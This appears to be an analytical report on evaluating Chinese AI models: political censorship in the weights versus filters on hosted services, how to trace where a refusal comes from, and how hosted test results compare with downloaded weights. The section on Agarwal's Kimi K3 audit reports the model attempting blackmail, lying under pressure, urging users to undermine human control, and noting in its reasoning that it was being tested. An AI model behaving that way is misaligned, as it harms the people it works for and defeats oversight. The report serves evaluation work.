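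NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), so filters on DeepSeek's service can't explain the result. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

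CAISI later scored Kimi K2 Thinking by the average share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored about the same in Chinese on the same test. CAISI had added questions and talking points since its DeepSeek report, and it warns against directly comparing scores from the two reports. Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% therefore don't show that Kimi was more than twice as censored.

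These scores measure agreement, so a model that declined every question could score well. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for refusals and evasive answers from DeepSeek R1. They collected questions on 96 topics from social media and GPT-4o, discarded any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored in English. They then translated these into three other languages:

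| Language | Share censored by R1 |
|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) |
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Farsi | 61.2% |

Explicit refusals made up 2.7% of the censored English answers. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China. A tester who searched only for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all the censorship.

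Naseh and colleagues also found large differences between related models. DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed through Microsoft's cloud, censored about 13% of the same prompts, and six small models distilled from R1 censored 0.3% or less. They had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the contrast. But R1 also censored more than 90% of a new set of questions on 86 of the 96 topics, so selection doesn't explain its high rate.

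In another experiment, researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. Comparing two sibling models on skill tests wouldn't reveal a change like this.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports a test that the company Interpretic AI ran in October 2026 on Qwen3.8-27B, a current open model. Interpretic asked it 145 political questions in Chinese and had another language model grade the answers. The grader classified 98 of the 113 sensitive answers (87%) as censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to four, which suggests that the censorship was in the weights. Interpretic didn't name the grader or say whether people had checked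 its grades, and no outside group had replicated the measurement by 1 November.

The questions come from a study Pan and Xu published in February 2026. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), the study compared nine Chinese and non-Chinese models. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

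Removing refusals may not remove the slant. Interpretic cautions that a full answer isn't necessarily correct. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official opinion guidance embedded in them. Testers should therefore check both whether the model answers and whether its facts are correct.

### Political censorship added by the service

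A full comparison would put the same questions to the app, the API and a local copy of the model. Few comparisons have been published, and most are partial. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's censorship appears both in DeepSeek's online chatbot and in privately run copies. This shows that the weights contribute to the censorship, but not how much the service adds.

In May 2025, SpeechMap, a public research project, found that Alibaba's open Qwen3 models censored many topics critical of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, less in English and only sometimes in Finnish. The hosted Qwen-Max also returned many API errors, which SpeechMap interpreted as an extra layer of censorship. That is plausible, but only the error codes could show which errors came from a filter and which were ordinary faults.

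The clearest evidence of a service effect comes from a test on company reports. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Moonshot's own API rejected 20 financial questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests to Moonshot's backend through an intermediary. The rejections therefore most likely came from the access route rather than the model's weights.

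Such blocks were rare on this material. Across 23,736 attempts with eight models from Chinese providers, 18 refusals remained in the final data, or 0.08%. The main trigger was a Chinese political leader's name in the passages supplied with the question. This could also affect agents with web search, because a search for a harmless question may return a page that triggers the filter.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused requests to help organise collective action much more often than requests to express a political position. They did so even when the action was lawful, peaceful and in support of the government. A tester who asks only for opinions could therefore miss much of the censorship.

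### Finding the source of a refusal

The first step is to separate filter errors from refusals that the model wrote. Each company marks its blocks differently:

| Company | Sign of a filter block |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | The error data_inspection_failed, often naming the input or the output |
| DeepSeek | content_filter as the reason the answer stopped |
| Moonshot | The error content_filter, with a message that the request was "high risk" |

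Moonshot returns the same error for blocked inputs and blocked outputs, so a tester can't tell from the error whether the model had begun to answer. A filter could also return a polite sentence instead of an error. Stock wording doesn't prove that a filter supplied the reply, because R1 also produces stock replies when its weights are run without any filter. A tester with the published weights can calculate the probability that the model would generate that sentence. If the probability is extremely low under every plausible setting, the service probably supplied the sentence or ran a different checkpoint.

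The next step is to send the same prompt by all three routes, with the same settings and no tools where possible:

| App | API | Local copy | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The weights, though a filter may block it too |
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | A filter on both services, or a different checkpoint |
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | The app's filter, hidden prompt or search results |
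| Answers | Answers | Refuses | A different checkpoint, or context added by the service |

An identity test on harmless prompts can help rule out the possibility that the hosted service runs a different checkpoint. Qwen4-Max has no local results to compare with the hosted ones. Testers can run Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-35B-A3B locally instead, but even if the substitute answers a prompt that the hosted Qwen4-Max refuses, the refusal could still come from Qwen4-Max's own weights. Error codes are therefore better evidence of where the refusal comes from.

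Asking the same questions in another language can help detect a filter in the hosted service, but only if the results are compared with those from a local copy. A keyword filter may miss a translated question, but R1 also censored fewer prompts in Farsi than in Chinese, so a drop in refusals could come from the model itself. Suppose a local copy refuses 80% of questions in Chinese and 60% in Farsi, while the service refuses 98% and 60%. The service's extra refusals in Chinese would suggest a filter that works mainly in that language.

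Testers also need to run each prompt several times, because a model's answers vary. If the API refuses a prompt in three of 20 attempts and the local copy refuses it in none of 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Ten refusals against none would be strong evidence of a difference. Testers should alternate between the API and the local copy, so that an update partway through doesn't affect only one of them.

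Repeating the same prompts every few weeks can reveal unannounced changes. If filter errors increase while the model's written refusals stay the same, the host has probably changed the filter. If the written refusals change, a new checkpoint or hidden prompt is more likely. The local copy is a control because its weights stay fixed.

### Why neither result can replace the other

For a harmful request, the layers combine as follows, with each probability conditional on the steps before it:

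P(user gets harmful help) = P(input passes) × P(model complies) × P(output passes)

Suppose the input filter passes 60% of harmful requests, the model complies with 80% of those, and the output filter passes half of the resulting answers. Users would get harmful help on 24% of harmful requests. A tester with a local copy might measure the 80%, which is weak evidence of how well the service protects its users.

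The hosted service's behavior is just as weak as evidence about the underlying model. A service that gives harmful help 24% of the time could have a compliant model behind strong filters, or a cautious model with no filters. If someone stole the weights or the host removed the filters, the compliant model would be far more dangerous.

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) ran into this problem with an American model. A safeguard rejected 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached OpenAI's o3-mini. If o3-mini had answered 2% of the remaining inputs unsafely, its unsafe-response rate across the whole set could have been anywhere from 1% to 46%, depending on how it would have handled the rejected ones. The study found that DeepSeek-R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses, but the safeguard may account for some of that gap.

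Blocked requests also distort measurements of skill. If Alibaba's filter blocks 20 of 100 hacking tasks and Qwen4-Max solves 40 of the other 80, its success rate is 50% on the tasks it received. Counting the blocked tasks as failures would lower the rate to 40% and make the model look less skilled than its open sibling. Leaving them out can still mislead, because the filter may have blocked the most dangerous tasks, where the gap between the two models could differ. The tester should report the blocked tasks separately and compare the models only on tasks that reached both.

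## Models tested both as a service and as downloaded weights

Some Chinese models are available only as a hosted service for a few days or weeks before their developers publish the weights. Evaluators can test such a model through the service, test it again using the downloaded weights, and see how well one set of results would have predicted the other.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its service on 16 July 2026. A week later, four days before the weights were due to be released, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills based on two tests.

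ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, averaged over the tasks. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

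The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. The two most reliable models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

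The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't explain those specifics or name the host, which was presumably Moonshot or a company working with it, since the weights weren't public yet. The institutes' estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, whose tasks all concern one piece of software. The simulated network had no defenders, and one completion in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

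### The missing test of the download

AISI had said it would test K3 once the weights were public. That test would be the most direct check on whether results from the hosted K3 hold for the downloaded model, but neither institute appears to have published one. They updated the joint assessment on 12 August, about two weeks after Moonshot released the weights, but it still describes the release as upcoming.

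If the institutes repeat the tests, comparing the number of completed attacks won't be very informative. With ten attempts on each version, the downloaded model would have to complete seven before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. ExploitBench is more sensitive, but its scores can change for other reasons. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report on that model, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the K3 assessment later that month. A gap of two or three points between the hosted and downloaded K3 would therefore be weak evidence that they differ.

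The security company Irregular did test a self-hosted copy of K3. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of them. K3 solved none of the tasks in FrontierCyber, which requires new research on real targets. Irregular ranked K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models, as the two institutes had.

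This agreement is reassuring, but it is a weak test. On ExploitBench's 400-point scale, K3 scored about 70 points above GLM-5.2 and 330 below the top US models. The downloaded model could therefore score 50 points lower than the hosted one, or 300 points higher, and still have the same rank.

Other results from hosted models could be checked the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 17 July that K3 correctly answered 46% of the questions in its AA-Omniscience test and had a hallucination rate of 51%. Repeating the test on the downloaded weights would show whether they match the hosted model in knowledge and willingness to guess.

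### The same model on Moonshot's service and on another host

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the published weights on Together, an independent host. The audit concentrated on propensities and refusals:

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Published weights on Together |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blackmail in a role-played scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure to lie | 0.94 | 0.51 |
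| Tries to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refuses unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

A tester who used either version to predict the other would have been badly wrong on most of these measures. But the results don't show that the weights differed, because Agarwal tested the two versions under different conditions. K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together, and only Moonshot's service had a filter.

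The filter explains most of the refusals of harmless requests, which came back as empty replies. It also blanked the replies to 93% of the questions in a multiple-choice biology test, on which the unfiltered model evidently scored 89%. A tester with access only to Moonshot's service would have learned very little about the model's knowledge of biology.

The blackmail result probably has more to do with reasoning. Agarwal read 100 reasoning traces, apparently from the blackmail test on Moonshot's service, and in every one the model wrote that it was being tested. So the filter let those prompts through, although it could still have removed some answers. Running the weights on Together with reasoning switched on would help settle this. If the blackmail rate fell to around 4%, reasoning would be the likely cause. If it stayed above 20%, the filter or another difference between the hosts would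 be a more likely explanation.

Agarwal did the audit alone, and Moonshot had not yet responded when it came out. The logs are public, so others can check the scoring.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on other hosts

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July without using the developers' services. It gave them 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

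CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields, running the model on rented cloud processors. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two.

The choice of tests is a more likely explanation for this gap than DeepSeek's service running a better model than the one it published. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used non-public tasks. On GPQA Diamond, which both organisations ran, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score. That check would reveal a badly configured copy, but it could miss a moderate difference in skill because strong models score close together on that test.

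CAISI took a similar approach with GLM-5.2, running the weights at 8-bit precision because Z.ai seemed to do the same for its customers. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' own services could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Agarwal's refusal figures for K3 show how large such a difference can be.

| Evaluation | Model | Access | Evidence about the developer's service |
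|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Hosted, before the weights were public | Direct, if Moonshot was the host |
| Irregular | Kimi K3 | Self-hosted weights | Indirect, for capabilities |
| Agarwal | Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service and Together | Direct, but with different settings on the two hosts |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not through the developers | Indirect, for capabilities |
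| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weights on CAISI's cloud servers | Indirect, for capabilities |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Weights on CAISI's cloud servers | Indirect, for capabilities |

Some evidence suggests that the choice of host matters little for a rough estimate of capability. AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately, with largely different hacking tasks, and both found it comparable to Opus 4.6. But neither used Z.ai's service, so their tests could not have detected a difference specific to that service.

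The indirect results also assume that the developer serves the published checkpoint. Concordia later assessed a version called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a name that suggests DeepSeek updated the model in August. CAISI's April results are weaker evidence about the service after that.

### Whether the test set-ups understate these models

Critics of the K3 assessment argue that its token limit penalises models that reason at length. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, a thousand steps use 100 million tokens, even though most of the text is the same each time.

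AISI's limit seems to count repeated text. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with V4-Pro cost $1.19, but 100 million tokens of new input would have cost $174 at the prices CAISI listed in May. Even if DeepSeek had cut its prices substantially by July, nearly all the tokens must have been text the service had already processed. A model that writes long reasoning and keeps it in the conversation will therefore reach such a limit in fewer steps.

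AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably understates open models slightly, but two of its findings suggest that more tokens would not have changed the ranking much. When it raised the token limit on short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 while it still had tokens left. But if K3 was still gaining steps as it approached 100 million tokens, the limit probably held it back.

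Scoring rules can matter more than token limits. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran ExploitBench inside Claude Code and pooled three runs, counting a milestone if the model reached it in any of them. A model with a 32% chance of reaching a milestone in each of three independent runs would reach it at least once 69% of the time. Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, so the real increase would be smaller. Even so, a pooled score for the downloaded model can't be compared with a single-run score for the hosted one.

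### Qwen3.8-Max in August

Alibaba first offered a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, and NDTV reported that the company planned to release the weights. Alibaba released them within a week of launching the finished model.

The closest thing to a comparison of the service and the downloaded weights is Alibaba's scores against NVIDIA's for the 16-bit download. On the 400-point scale, Alibaba's scores are 15 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam and 124 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But the test conditions differed, and Alibaba may also have tested the download, in which case these scores don't compare the service with the download.

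If Alibaba's service now runs only newer snapshots, a comparison under equal conditions may no longer be possible. The best record of the original hosted model would then be the answers that testers saved from the service in early August.

### Recording predictions before the weights appear

Chinese developers gave evaluators at least four opportunities in under four months to predict a hosted model's results and then check them on the weights:

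| Model | Hosted from | Weights available |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August | Within a week |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About two weeks later |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 5 November |

A validation for the next such launch could work as follows:

1. Before the launch, run the restricted test on the developer's latest open model and on an unrelated open model of similar strength.
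2. While the new model is available only as a service, give it the anchor items. Save every answer with the date, model name and settings.
3. Predict its score on the restricted test, with a 95% interval. Make a second prediction from the unrelated model and a third that assumes no change from the older sibling.
4. Publish a hash of the predictions and the analysis plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which will no longer match if anyone edits the file.
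5. When the weights appear, use an identity test to compare the download's answers with the saved ones.
6. Run the restricted test privately on the download, then publish all the predictions and results.

The identity test is necessary because the developer may change the model before releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Z.ai released them after two weeks of evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Z.ai retrained the model during that time, a wrong prediction about refusals could be due to the retraining rather than a fault in the method.

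Moonshot's figures for K3 and K3.1 Pro show how such a prediction could fail. K3 scored 33.3% on exploiting software flaws. If a tester had used the company's long coding tasks as anchors, on which K3.1 Pro was 38 points ahead, they would have predicted 38% for the newer model. It scored 81%. Allowing for offsets that vary between fields by 95 points, as they did between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, would have given a 95% interval of about 17 to 65%, which is still too low. Practice hacking tasks might have made better anchors. Testers can now check this by running both models, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the weights, but it is too late for a blind prediction.

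The score for a prediction should penalise both wide intervals and misses. For a 95% interval, a standard rule is

penalty = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the result falls outside it

The interval from 17 to 65% is 48 percentage points wide and misses by 16, so its penalty is 48 + 640 = 688. An interval from 0 to 100%, which rules nothing out, would have had a penalty of only 100.

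One launch can't show whether the intervals are generally the right width. If they are, and the predictions are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that seven or fewer out of ten intervals will contain the result. But predictions about the same model tend to fail together, because a model that is unexpectedly strong on one hacking test is likely to be strong on others. Ten tests on K3.1 Pro therefore provide much less evidence than ten tests spread over several launches. Those launches should include more than one developer, since a method that works for Moonshot's models may not work for Alibaba's.
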